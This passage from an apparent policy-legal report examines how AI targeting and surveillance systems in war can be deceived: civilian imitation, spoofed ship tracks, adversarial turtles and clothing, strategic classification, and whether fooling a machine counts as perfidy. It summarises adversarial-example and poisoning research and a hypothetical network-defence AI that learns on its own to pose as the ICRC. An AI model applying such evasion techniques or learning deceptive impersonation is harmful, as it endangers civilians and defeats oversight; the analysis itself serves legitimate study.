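| The apparent purpose of an action | A fighter carries a bomb along the path that farmers take to their fields | Fighters join a wedding convoy, and the whole convoy resembles a group of fighters |
| A signal | A tanker under sanctions broadcasts the identity of a scrapped ship | A false track shows a warship entering another country's waters |
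| The model's reading of an input | Printed clothing hides a person from a detector | A surface pattern makes software label a harmless object a rifle |

### Imitation and the Marines' test

People can imitate civilian routine without any technology, and a better camera does not expose the imitation. If a man carries explosives to a field at dawn in a farmer's sack, the sensor data are accurate and the label "person carrying sack" is correct. The mistake comes later, when somebody infers his purpose.

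People can also defeat software by moving in ways its developers did not expect. The US research agency DARPA built a detector to warn a squad of people approaching it. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts the test from a book by Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI. For six days Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, eight Marines tried to touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The software detected none of the eight, although a DARPA official could hear the two in the box giggling.

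Scharre attributes the failure to distributional shift, meaning that the software's input differed from its training data. The software was trained to recognise people walking, and a somersaulting Marine did not look like someone walking.

This was a game with eight players and a small training set, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, let alone now. Developers can add somersaults and boxes to the training data. The Marines' easy success is still worrying, because nothing in the account suggests that they had technical knowledge of the model. They had to avoid looking human. A fighter who only wants to pass for a farmer has an easier task, which is to copy behaviour that the software has already learnt to treat as innocent.

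### False positions and identities

Armies have long fed false signals to each other's sensors. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped electronic detectors along jungle trails. Communist soldiers sent animals past them, left bags of urine beside devices that detected people by smell, and played recordings of vehicles next to microphones. American bombers then attacked empty jungle.

The best-documented recent cases involve ships. Most large vessels on international voyages must broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), mainly to prevent collisions. In February 2021, AIS tracks showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres, but the Swedish navy said the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes the investigation that followed. Analysts identified a technical pattern in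 those tracks, searched for it worldwide, and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European. For 15 of these vessels, they could compare the suspect track with a satellite image taken at the same time, and in every case there was no ship at the stated position.

Some of the false tracks made warships look aggressive. In June 2021 AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing from Odessa to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea, while a live webcam showed it still in port. A few days later the ship did pass through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. Global Fishing Watch warns that somebody could use a false track to justify an attack. Its analysts did not establish who made the tracks.

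A newer example comes from the conflict between the United States and Iran. On 22 November 2026 a supertanker under the name Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on tracking websites, and by the next day it seemed to have sailed past the American blockade outside the Strait of Hormuz. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), it had no permanent ship number and no record of earlier voyages. The tracking company MarineTraffic judged that the signals were spoofed, and analysts thought the ship might not exist. Before the war, tankers carrying Iranian oil under US sanctions often broadcast false positions or used the identities of demolished ships.

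Interference with satellite navigation also affects honest crews. Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, reports that it affects up to 1,000 ships a day near Hormuz. Attempts to detect spoofing can produce false alarms. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), a study of how to find false positions in AIS data, calls the task "inherently uncertain". For example, vessels can appear to jump across the map because several use the same placeholder number, some under labels such as "NATO SHIP".

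An observer also cannot treat switching off AIS as a sign of guilt, because crews have good reason to do it. Hilotin's *Hormuz shipping mystery* describes a sevenfold rise in Saudi oil loadings as tankers switched off AIS. The Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant ships on threats, said in its November *Update 113 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) that Iranian attacks and radio challenges in the Strait of Hormuz particularly affected vessels with AIS on. It also said that ships in the Gulf of Oman, where the US Navy enforces its blockade, were expected to keep AIS on unless security threats prevented it. A captain who passes through both has to choose between being easier for Iran to find and looking suspicious to the Americans.

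Lavender reportedly mistook people using militants' old phones for militants. Those mistakes may have been accidental, but a militant could cause the same mistake deliberately by giving his phone to someone else.

### Inputs that fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Early examples were digital images, and many stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues set out to make one that worked from many angles. They simulated a toy turtle under varying viewpoints, distances and lighting. They adjusted its surface colours until an image classifier tended to label it a rifle across those conditions, while limiting how far the colours could depart from the original. Then they 3D-printed the turtle and took 100 photographs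 of it.

The classifier identified the altered turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as a turtle in two, and as something else in 16. It classified an unaltered print correctly every time. The team also designed a baseball to pass for an espresso, but this was less successful. The classifier identified it as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10.

The team had chosen "rifle" at random, but the result is clearly relevant to framing someone, because a person looking at the photographs would see a turtle. However, the attackers had the advantage of full access to the classifier, which was an ordinary one for everyday photographs, and the experiment did not involve a weapon's sensors or a person carrying the object.

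*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) warns that an enemy could exploit such weaknesses in autonomous weapons to induce friendly fire or attacks on civilians. It also describes poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. A targeting model could be especially exposed to poisoning if its training labels come from informants or past strikes that nobody has checked.

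More recent experiments have focused on hiding people. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people turning in circles. A common detector with no added defence missed the wearer in 96 per cent of images. With each of nine published defences, it still missed the wearer in at least 64 per cent. The researchers had designed the pattern using defended versions of the detector, so an attacker who knew less might do worse. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) addresses that limitation with patterns meant to work on more than one detector. Its printed patches, 24 centimetres square, hid people in real scenes and still worked despite ordinary changes in pose and viewpoint.

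Movement can make adversarial patches much less effective at hiding people from a detector. *AdvSerial* (2026) reports tests in which a detector found people in ordinary clothes every time. One adversarial pattern cut the detection rate to 8 per cent for a person standing still, but only to 53 per cent for someone walking and 49 per cent for someone running. A more natural-looking pattern never reduced it below 72 per cent. In trials at three metres, the patches' effect also varied with the camera angle.

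These experiments show that a detector's perfect score on cooperative subjects is a poor guide to how it will perform against people trying to defeat it. They do not show that a soldier in a patterned shirt could hide from a military drone, which usually films from above and from much further away, where a printed pattern may blur into a few pixels.

### Strategic classification

The computer science paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) presents a general model of how people respond to being classified. It gives the example of a school that notices pupils from homes with many books do better. If the school starts admitting children on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. The number of books then stops predicting success. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim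 at it.

The model is a game with two moves. An institution first publishes a classifier f. Each person, who starts with features x, may then change them to x′ at a cost of c(x, x′). The person makes the change if

f(x′) − f(x) > c(x, x′),

that is, if the gain from a better label exceeds the cost. Hardt and colleagues score acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person will pay anything less than 2 to be accepted. The institution should choose its classifier with these reactions in mind, because its accuracy depends on how people behave after they have adapted.

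A fighter who is mistaken for a civilian may survive, so he will put up with a lot of inconvenience to look like one. He can leave his rifle at home, travel by day or stop using a phone, so long as he can still fight.

In the earlier example, software monitors 100,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the civilians. Suppose 80 of the fighters learn to behave so that it flags them at the same rate as civilians.

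| | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters who have not adapted | 90 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Fighters who have adapted | none yet | about 1 of 80 |
| Civilians | 999 of 99,900 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 8.3% | 1.8% |

The software now finds about 19 fighters instead of 90, but it flags as many civilians as before. An army might not notice the change, because total flags fall by only about 7 per cent, from 1,089 to 1,018. If developers retest the software on old footage, it will still appear to catch 90 per cent of fighters. A second check on the flagged people would remove some of the civilians, but it could not find the 79 disguised fighters the software had missed.

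### Who pays for the adaptation?

Fighters can adapt as a group by sharing what they learn after each strike, and their commanders can issue instructions. In 2013 an al-Qaeda manual listing 22 ways to avoid drone attacks turned up in Mali. A farmer has no such organisation and may not know that anyone considers his routine suspicious. Even if he does, he may have to irrigate at night because that is when the village gives him water.

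*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the average cost that people who deserve a favourable label would have to bear to get it. It proves that, under broad assumptions about costs, making a classifier more accurate against gaming also increases this burden. In its main example, a bank that expects applicants to inflate their credit scores can require a higher score, but creditworthy applicants must then meet it too. The burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap can widen as the bank gets better at countering gaming.

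The military equivalent would be to demand stronger signs of innocence before treating anyone as a civilian. Families with money could buy a daytime water pump or move away, while their poorer neighbours would remain exposed to attack. This policy would also conflict with the presumption of civilian protection, under which civilians do not have to earn their status by changing their habits. The stakes also differ from those in lending, where a refused borrower can usually apply again.

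The model leaves out framing, where one person's actions make another look like a target. In the model, people change only their own features, bear the burden of doing so, and aim to improve their own label. When fighters join a wedding convoy, they change how the guests appear, and the guests may be killed because of a change they did not choose.

### Possible defences

An army's most obvious defence is to keep its targeting rules secret. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but call it "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from results. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) also assumes that people who cannot see a rule still try to manipulate their features. In a war, each strike gives survivors some evidence of what the enemy is looking for.

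Secrecy can even make the classifier less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the difference between a classifier's error when people have to guess the rule and its error when they know it. People tend to change just enough to satisfy the rule as they understand it, so many end up close to its boundary, where a slight misunderstanding puts them on the wrong side. The classifier then rejects some qualified people it would have accepted if they had known the rule. In an experiment with loan-request data, secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from.

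Keeping a classifier secret can also reduce its errors, and publishing every detail of a targeting system would help fighters. But an army can tell civilians how to approach a checkpoint while keeping its sensor settings secret. This works only for acts that people can recognise and avoid, unlike the phone patterns that SKYNET looked for.

Retraining is another defence, but it works only until the other side adapts. The nine defences that Zhang and colleagues defeated included blotting out suspicious parts of an image, suppressing unusual values inside the model and training on altered images. One of them protected a detector well against patches of the usual size, but it no longer helped when the researchers enlarged the patches by half and designed them with the defence in mind. In 2019 DARPA began a programme called GARD to develop more general defences, but the 2025 results suggest that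 the problem is far from solved.

Retraining the software on the fighters' new behaviour also puts the civilians they imitate under suspicion. Suppose the 80 adapted fighters have copied the routine of 10,000 farmers, and the army responds by having the software flag everyone who follows that routine. It will flag all 80 fighters, but also the 10,000 farmers. Counting the people it flags for other reasons, fewer than 1 per cent of those flagged will be fighters.

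Combining several types of sensor works better against false signals than against imitation. Satellite images exposed the phantom warships because there were no real ships where the faked radio data placed them. Sharma (2026) points out in *Dark Transits in Hormuz* that a tanker that switches off AIS remains visible to radar and satellites. But checking a track against satellite images requires an image of the right place at the right time, and Global Fishing Watch had none for many of its suspect tracks. Researchers have also begun to attack other sensors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) follows earlier work on clothing meant to hide people from infrared detectors and on patches meant to fool more than one type of camera. Fooling several sensors at once should still be harder than fooling one. Extra sensors add little against imitation, because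 they would all correctly record a man walking to a field. Similarly, radar can find a silent tanker, but it can't answer Sharma's question of whether the captain went silent for security or for concealment.

The most promising defence is to rely on features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam, where a spammer can easily reword a message but defeats its purpose if he removes the link to malicious software. A bomb-layer can likewise change his clothes, phone and working hours, but he still has to get a bomb to the road. That act is the hardest for him to give up, and it is also the conduct that matters in law. But such acts are brief and often hidden, so an army that waits to see one may have only minutes to respond.

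A useful feature has to be both hard for fighters to avoid and rare among civilians. A developer who considered only how hard features are to fake might favour age, sex and home village, but many civilians share these with fighters.

### Would people be harder to fool?

People are easy to deceive too. In 1944 an American unit of 1,100 men used inflatable tanks and recorded sounds to impersonate much larger forces. The crews watching the Uruzgan convoy misjudged it even though no enemy was trying to deceive them. Someone who copies a farmer's behaviour well enough will probably fool both an analyst and a program.

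People's mistakes are usually less uniform than a model's. One soldier may overlook the man with the fir tree, but another may notice the tree moving or hear the giggling. Identical copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works against one is likely to work against the rest of the fleet until somebody updates them. Tests of a single set of clothes against nine defences suggest that different models can share weaknesses too. But having more people watch does not always prevent a mistake, as the extra screeners at Uruzgan showed.

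People can also doubt an answer that makes no sense. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. We can't judge from one success how often officers would overrule a machine, but his decision explains why Amoroso and colleagues want human control as a "fail-safe".

That safeguard works much better against framing than against disguise. An analyst who sees a photograph of the turtle will reject the label "rifle", but nobody reviews a fighter the software has ignored. To catch disguises, analysts would have to examine some people the software did not flag. They would also need the original images, because a label or an automatic explanation can mislead them. In one experiment that Amoroso and colleagues describe, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The software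 still recognised the truck, but its explanation pointed only to the cloudy sky behind it.

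## Is it perfidy to deceive a targeting machine?

The Marines who hid under a cardboard box would have broken no rule if they had used it against a real enemy, because IHL lets armies deceive each other in most ways. But a fighter who walks up to a checkpoint dressed as a farmer in order to kill the guards commits perfidy, because he exploits their duty to spare civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether the rule against perfidy also applies when only software is deceived.

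### What article 37 prohibits

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary "by resort to perfidy". *Perfidy and ruses of war*, in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre, lists four elements that must all be present for a breach. The deceiver must invite the adversary's confidence. That confidence must concern protection under IHL, so that the adversary believes either that the law protects him, as when he walks out to negotiate, or that it requires him to spare someone else. The deceiver must intend to betray that confidence. Finally, the deception must lead to an adversary's death, injury or capture.

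These elements exclude many deceptions. Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), three Australian military lawyers, conclude in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* that an army may disguise a drone as a bird, which soldiers might not think to shoot at, because animals have no special protection in IHL. Damage to property is not enough, so a saboteur who poses as a civilian and blows up an empty fuel depot does not breach article 37. Article 37 does not mention failed attempts. According to Sean Price (2020), in *Perfidy in Cyberspace*, the ICRC's commentary includes them in the prohibition, but the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, were divided.

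States also disagree about capture. The ICRC considers perfidious capture illegal under customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the Protocol. The American manual says it may be permissible, and most of the Tallinn experts agreed. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers only treacherous killing and wounding. Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service, reports no international case law on the civil-war version of that crime.

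In 2008, Colombian government forces rescued hostages from FARC guerrillas by arriving in a white helicopter and posing as a humanitarian organisation. They also captured two guerrillas. Governments and the ICRC almost universally accepted the operation. The treaty rules for civil wars, which applied in Colombia, do not mention perfidy, but the ICRC holds that customary law prohibits it there too.

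### Ruses and emblems

Article 37 expressly permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without abusing a legal protection. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The inflatable tanks used as decoys in 1944 were ruses.

A separate rule, article 38, forbids the improper use of protective emblems and signals such as the red cross and the flag of truce, whether or not anyone comes to harm. In Price's example, an army sends out a few soldiers under a flag of truce merely to delay the enemy. This misuses the flag, but it does not breach article 37, since nobody dies. But article 38 is narrower than article 37 in one respect, because it covers only recognised signs and not other ways of acting like a protected person. Henderson and colleagues point out that a soldier breaks it if he wears a false ICRC armband to scout an enemy prison camp, but not if he only tells the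 guards that he works for the ICRC.

### When does acting like a civilian become perfidy?

Article 37 gives feigned surrender, feigned wounds and feigned civilian status as examples of perfidy. Surrender is usually the clearest, since a soldier who raises his hands and then throws a grenade has plainly invited trust. Civilian status is harder, because people look like civilians most of the time without trying to. An early draft referred to disguising combatants in civilian clothing, but the drafters changed this to feigning "civilian, non-combatant status" because a rule about clothing might have led to the punishment of fighters entitled to be prisoners of war.

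Under an exception in Article 44(3), fighters who carry their arms openly can fight without uniforms and not commit perfidy. Henderson and colleagues cite the view that this exception is for rare situations and hardly applies to government troops. A guerrilla in a farmer's shirt can rely on it if he carries his rifle on his shoulder, but not if he hides the rifle in a sack of seed until he reaches the sentries.

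For other cases, Henderson and colleagues ask whether the deceiver deliberately tried to invite confidence in his status or only took advantage of the enemy's poor observation. They developed the test for unmarked underwater drones shaped like fish, but it also works for people. If a fighter crosses a field at dusk and a drone operator takes him for a farmer, he has only benefited from a mistake. If he carries a hoe and stops to weed whenever the drone comes near, he is deliberately trying to pass as a farmer. He commits perfidy if he uses that deception to get close enough to kill someone, but he does not breach article 37 if he uses it only to get home alive, because it harms nobody.

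Much of what fighters do to escape a behaviour classifier, such as giving up their phones, is therefore lawful. To count as perfidy, the deception must also be the proximate cause of the harm. A fighter who pretends to be a farmer for a month and then attacks openly does not meet this condition, because the pretence did not proximately cause any deaths in the attack.

Henderson and colleagues add that a civilian cannot commit this kind of perfidy, because he cannot feign a status he already has. On that view, whether a man broke the law by disguising a bomb attack could depend on whether he belonged to an armed group. That seems too generous to the attacker, because a civilian on his way to plant a bomb has temporarily lost his protection from attack, and his peaceful appearance invites soldiers to treat him as if he still had it.

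### Who suffers when signs lose their meaning?

The ban on perfidy exists mainly to protect people who are not deceiving anyone. Soldiers who have seen a man with a white flag kill their comrades are likely to shoot at the next person carrying one, who may be sincere. Watts warns in *Law-of-War Perfidy* (2014) that a single act of perfidy can permanently end the possibility of humanitarian exchange between enemies. According to Price, the rule is meant to assure soldiers that an enemy may not lawfully exploit their respect for civilians, and to preserve enough trust for the two sides to negotiate an end to the war.

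### Does "confidence" require a human mind?

The Tallinn experts considered an attack on a pacemaker. In Price's version, an enemy sends malicious software to the pacemakers of senior American officials, whom Price assumes to be lawful targets. The devices accept it as an update from a civilian manufacturer. When the war starts, the enemy makes them malfunction and a few officials die, without anyone having deceived a human being. Most of the experts thought such an attack was perfidious, but a minority replied that "confidence presupposes human involvement".

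Price agrees with the minority. Article 37 is about leading an adversary "to believe" something, and a computer has no beliefs. It checks whether conditions are met and follows its program. The American offence of perfidy and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "persons". He also argues that a wider rule would protect the wrong thing. Armies may use each other's passwords because each is responsible for guarding its own, and he thinks they should guard their software the same way.

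Dora Velenczei, a legal researcher at Monash University, came to a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), she discusses Boothby's example of a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag, which an enemy exploits to attack personnel. The enemy has invited confidence, but perfidy presupposes "subjective reliance", which she thinks AI lacks. She also notes an emerging debate about whether the law should change. Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute also preferred the reading that only humans can be deceived, writing in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) that "machines cannot be fooled into anything".

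By June 2026 both had adopted a different reading. With Samuel White of the National University of Singapore, they argue in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) that lawyers should understand reliance functionally. On this view, a system relies on a signal if it classifies something as protected because of the signal and therefore holds back an otherwise lawful attack. They reason that the rule exists to keep protective signals dependable, whoever or whatever receives them. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper, had already cited a 1999 work for the view that it would be perfidy to manipulate enemy information systems into identifying American military targets as neutral.

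Price accepts that functional equivalence is the strongest objection to his position. If the officials had needed to approve the update on their phones, the same software would have killed them in the same way, and he would call it perfidy. He replies that the rule concerns deception between people, and that killing a combatant without such deception does not make communication between people less credible.

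That reply is fairly persuasive for pacemakers but much less so for a weapon that holds fire at a white flag. People gave it that instruction because they expected white flags to be sincere. After an ambush they may remove it, and then the next soldier who tries to surrender will die. The comparison with passwords also fails because, as Price himself points out, an army can keep a password secret and change it often, whereas a protective emblem works only if everyone knows it and it stays the same.

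The purpose of article 37 therefore favours the functional view for protective signals. The wording is still a serious obstacle in a criminal trial, because courts generally interpret offences narrowly and the definitions refer to persons. A tribunal could find that a state had breached article 37 and still be unable to convict the officer who planned the deception.

### The false medical convoy

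White and colleagues imagine a convoy on a contested road at dusk. Its vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian transponder codes, move like a medical evacuation and have digital signatures that match a register of protected vehicles. An AI surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, and a second system, which controls the weapons, does not fire. The vehicles are in fact uncrewed carriers. Minutes later they release armed drones, which kill or injure some of the defenders.

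| Element of article 37 | If confidence must be human | If reliance is functional |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation of confidence | Missing, because no person received the signals or believed them | Present, because the systems held fire on account of the signals |
| In a legal protection | The signals claim medical protection, but nobody believed the claim | Present |
| Intent to betray | The senders planned an ambush, but no human confidence existed for them to betray | Present, because the senders planned to exploit the restraint |
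| Death, injury or capture | Present | Present |
| Conclusion | Not perfidy | Perfidy |

Small changes in the facts would alter these answers. If an officer had seen the word "medical" on a screen and called off a strike, a person would have been deceived, and the ambush would be perfidy on either view. If the drones had destroyed only an uncrewed radar, it would not be perfidy on either view, because nobody would have been killed, injured or captured. As armies replace soldiers with machines, more deceptions of this kind will fall outside article 37, even though they endanger real ambulances just as much.

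The convoy probably breaks the law on either view, because article 38 also forbids misuse of protective signals. Kwik and the defence specialist Adriaan Wiese argue in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) that this rule applies whether the misuse deceives a human or a machine. The transponder codes are the clearest breach. Matching the register is less certainly a breach, because lawyers still dispute which digital identifiers count as protective indicators.

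If the carriers had sent no codes and had only driven like an evacuation, Article 38 would not apply, because a way of driving is not an emblem. If perfidy requires betraying a human's confidence, the ambush would probably be lawful. The disagreement therefore matters most for systems that classify targets by behaviour, since misuse of an emblem is already unlawful.

### Signals only a machine would recognise

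A deceiver may not need anything that looks like a protective sign. White and colleagues describe a transmission that sounds like random noise to people but makes the enemy's software report a medical convoy. They would treat it like a false emblem if somebody designed it to do this and then exploited the false report to cause harm.

Perfidy against a targeting machine is hard to distinguish from camouflage. Kwik separates patterns that force a system to output a protected label, such as "ICRC personnel", from patterns that merely prevent it from recognising a target. Intent to abuse the law is easier to establish for the first kind. However, as he points out in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), the deceivers cannot see the output of an enemy's system and may know only that soldiers who wear certain sunglasses do not get shot.

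The label can also mislead if the software labels everyone a civilian unless the evidence shows otherwise, a design an army might choose because it takes the presumption of civilian protection seriously. Any camouflage that worked against such software, including green face paint, would then produce the label "civilian". If the label alone decided whether a deception was perfidy, ordinary camouflage could become perfidy because the enemy had designed its software cautiously.

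A better test is what the deceiver intended to imitate, which design records can sometimes show. The researchers who made the toy turtle had to choose "rifle" as the false label before they could adjust the colours. Someone who had chosen "ambulance" would find it hard to argue that the result was camouflage.

Price proposes another solution for stickers that a weapon would classify as a red cross but people would not notice. He would extend the emblem rule to images intended to look like an emblem to a machine. This avoids arguments about what machines believe, but states would have to agree to it, and it would not cover imitated behaviour.

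### Deception that nobody planned

A learning system might discover the trick by itself. Kwik and Wiese consider software that defends a military network and learns by trial and error to reduce the number of successful attacks. It may find in past data that ICRC systems are attacked less often. If it can also create decoys, it may start presenting the network as the ICRC's, although nobody told it to. The scenario is hypothetical, but each ability it requires is plausible.

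Under the emblem rule, the operators' ignorance would not matter, because the ban is absolute. Kwik and Wiese suggest additional training that limits which identities the software may imitate. Perfidy, by contrast, requires intent, and White and colleagues confine their argument to deliberate deception by a system's designers or operators. They leave open what should happen when people deploy a system that could foreseeably learn such tactics. The intent seems clear if a commander learns from the records that his vehicles get through because the enemy takes them for ambulances, and then sends them on another attack.

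Intent to deceive may be difficult to prove. White and colleagues expect states to claim that a deception was an unforeseen result of machine learning, and think investigators would need access to the system and its design history. Kwik would infer intent from technical features. For example, a hidden trigger that lets an attacker choose exactly when and how the enemy's system fails is unlikely to be an accident. But the victim usually has only the records of the system that failed, while the attacker has the design documents and a strong motive to destroy them.

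For nearly 60 years, people speculated that a German raider had used perfidy to lure the Australian warship Sydney into range in 1941. Henderson and colleagues report that an Australian inquiry found no evidence for any of these theories in 2009.

### The compliance paradox

The more reliably a system responds to protective signals, the easier it is to exploit. White and colleagues call this the "compliance paradox". An enemy can probe a consistent system until he knows what makes it hold fire. Approaching in a fake ambulance would be more dangerous if the system sometimes fired on ambulances. White and colleagues argue that if the law did not treat the deception as perfidy, states would have a strong incentive to make their systems give less weight to protective signals.

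That is a good reason to have the ban, but the incentive remains if an enemy ignores the law. The soldiers in the convoy example would still die even if everyone agreed that article 37 applied. A ban can restrain states that care about their reputation, give prosecutors a basis for charges and stop a law-abiding army from using the trick itself, but it has little effect on a group that already attacks civilians openly.

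Obeying the law may still have military benefits, even after some betrayals. In *Law as "Friction"* (2026), Schmitt and Jensen argue that assessments of war misjudge the effects of legal compliance when they treat it only as a constraint. One plausible benefit is that enemy soldiers are more willing to surrender to an army, or to its machines, if they expect to survive.

Part of the answer has to be technical. The ICRC has developed a digital emblem that carries a certificate, which is much harder to forge than a painted cross, and it was recently tested in an exercise by NATO's cyber defence centre. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) considers radar beacons that an autonomous weapon could detect, so that it could destroy itself or signal a person to abort the attack. A beacon that anyone can copy has the same weakness as the painted cross. Even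 a certificate shows only that the sender holds the right credentials, which fighters might steal. Farmers and surrendering soldiers have no certificates, and there is no way to authenticate behaviour such as walking to a field.

Armies can also reduce what an enemy gains from a false signal. A system that recognises an ambulance must not fire on it, but the army does not have to let the ambulance drive up to its positions. Troops can stop a convoy at a distance and inspect it. The imaginary defenders made themselves vulnerable partly because their systems did nothing further after a decision not to shoot.

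### Civilians after a betrayal

Suppose 100 men carrying farm tools have approached an army post, and two of them were disguised fighters who killed a sentry. If the army then set its software to attack everyone who approached carrying farm tools, it would kill 98 innocent people for every two fighters, assuming the proportions stayed the same.

An enemy's deception does not remove civilians' protection from attack. Under article 51(3), civilians lose that protection only by taking a direct part in hostilities themselves. Article 51 also forbids attacks on civilians in reprisal, and a party keeps its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions, even when an enemy violates the article's prohibitions. Kwik applies the same principle to software that an enemy has unlawfully manipulated, so the army using it must still keep it reliable and minimise the risk to civilians.

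The disguised fighters gain no protection from their pretence, and soldiers who recognise them may attack them. The earlier killing is also a good reason for more caution about everyone else who approaches the post. Soldiers can put up barriers, give warnings and search people before letting them near, without treating a farmer as a fighter.

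## What limits on behaviour-based targeting have been proposed or adopted?

No treaty deals specifically with software that selects people for attack. The main proposals for one come from the ICRC and campaign groups. Engineers and military lawyers have suggested narrower limits, some of which would also apply when a person makes the final decision.

| Limit | Failure it addresses | What it leaves unsolved | Main supporters |
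|---|---|---|---|
| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | Sensors cannot establish direct participation, surrender or incapacity | Strikes that a person approves on a classifier's advice | ICRC, campaign groups |
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | Civilian cars and buildings that seem to have a military use | People in or near the object | ICRC |
| Limit time, area and situation | Changes between activation and strike | Errors inside the limits | ICRC; many governments, as a recommended measure |
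| Require an observed hostile act | Guesses about intent or membership | Acts that only look hostile, and harm done while waiting | Ronald Arkin comes closest |
| Require a person to verify each target | Labels that nobody checks | Reviewers who defer to the software | Many governments, though often only as general human control |
| Let software stop attacks but not start them | Protected people whom soldiers overlook | Civilians the software also overlooks, and fighters who imitate them | Arkin in part, some defence researchers |

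### Banning autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". Judging every possible strike in advance is feasible for warships, whose status seldom changes, but much harder for people. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

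One objection is that some battlefields contain no civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, argue that even a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters may be lawful in such places. But soldiers can surrender or be wounded there too. The ICRC adds that using such weapons in swarms could violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors, because they would probably attack many soldiers who were hors de combat. The objection is stronger for attacks so brief that nobody has time to surrender.

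The ICRC also relies on precedent. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them. Most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after deciding that restrictions on their use had not protected civilians well enough, but kept anti-vehicle mines lawful. The comparison with mines is apt because mines are simple autonomous weapons. It also shows that a ban can be fragile, since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

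The ban would not have prevented the strikes at Uruzgan, Barisha or Kabul, where people chose the targets. The ICRC's paper excludes decision-support systems, so an army that accepted the ban could keep a classifier like Lavender and have an officer approve each name.

### Limiting objects, places and times

The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. IHL also allows attacks on civilian objects that have become military through their use, purpose or location, but that status may be brief. For example, a civilian car carrying soldiers to the front is a target only while it does so. A weapon designed to detect a type of military submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship by mistake, but one designed to detect utility trucks taken over by soldiers may hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

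John Canning, a US Navy engineer, proposed a related rule in 2006, that machines should target machines and people should target people. Either rule would stop an autonomous weapon from attacking a white Corolla because of how its driver behaved. Neither fully protects people inside military objects, because a weapon that recognises only a tank could attack it while the crew is climbing out with their hands up.

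Limits on time and area reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. Suppose ten civilians an hour walk past a weapon that wrongly selects 1 per cent of passers-by, and its errors are independent. The chance that it selects at least one civilian is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 per cent in one hour, and

1 − 0.99⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 99 per cent in two days.

The weapon is just as accurate on the second day, but by then 480 people have passed it. A commander can reduce the risk of a mistaken attack by shortening the mission or fencing off the area, without improving the software. The ICRC would go further and allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, which would exclude them from most fighting in inhabited towns.

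### Waiting for an unmistakable act

Arkin thinks a ban could deprive civilians of protection that machines might eventually provide. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) starts with how badly people behave in war. In an American military survey in Iraq in 2006, about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Arkin argues that a robot would not feel anger or fear and could combine information from more sensors than a soldier can follow. It could also hold its fire in uncertain cases because it would not need to protect itself.

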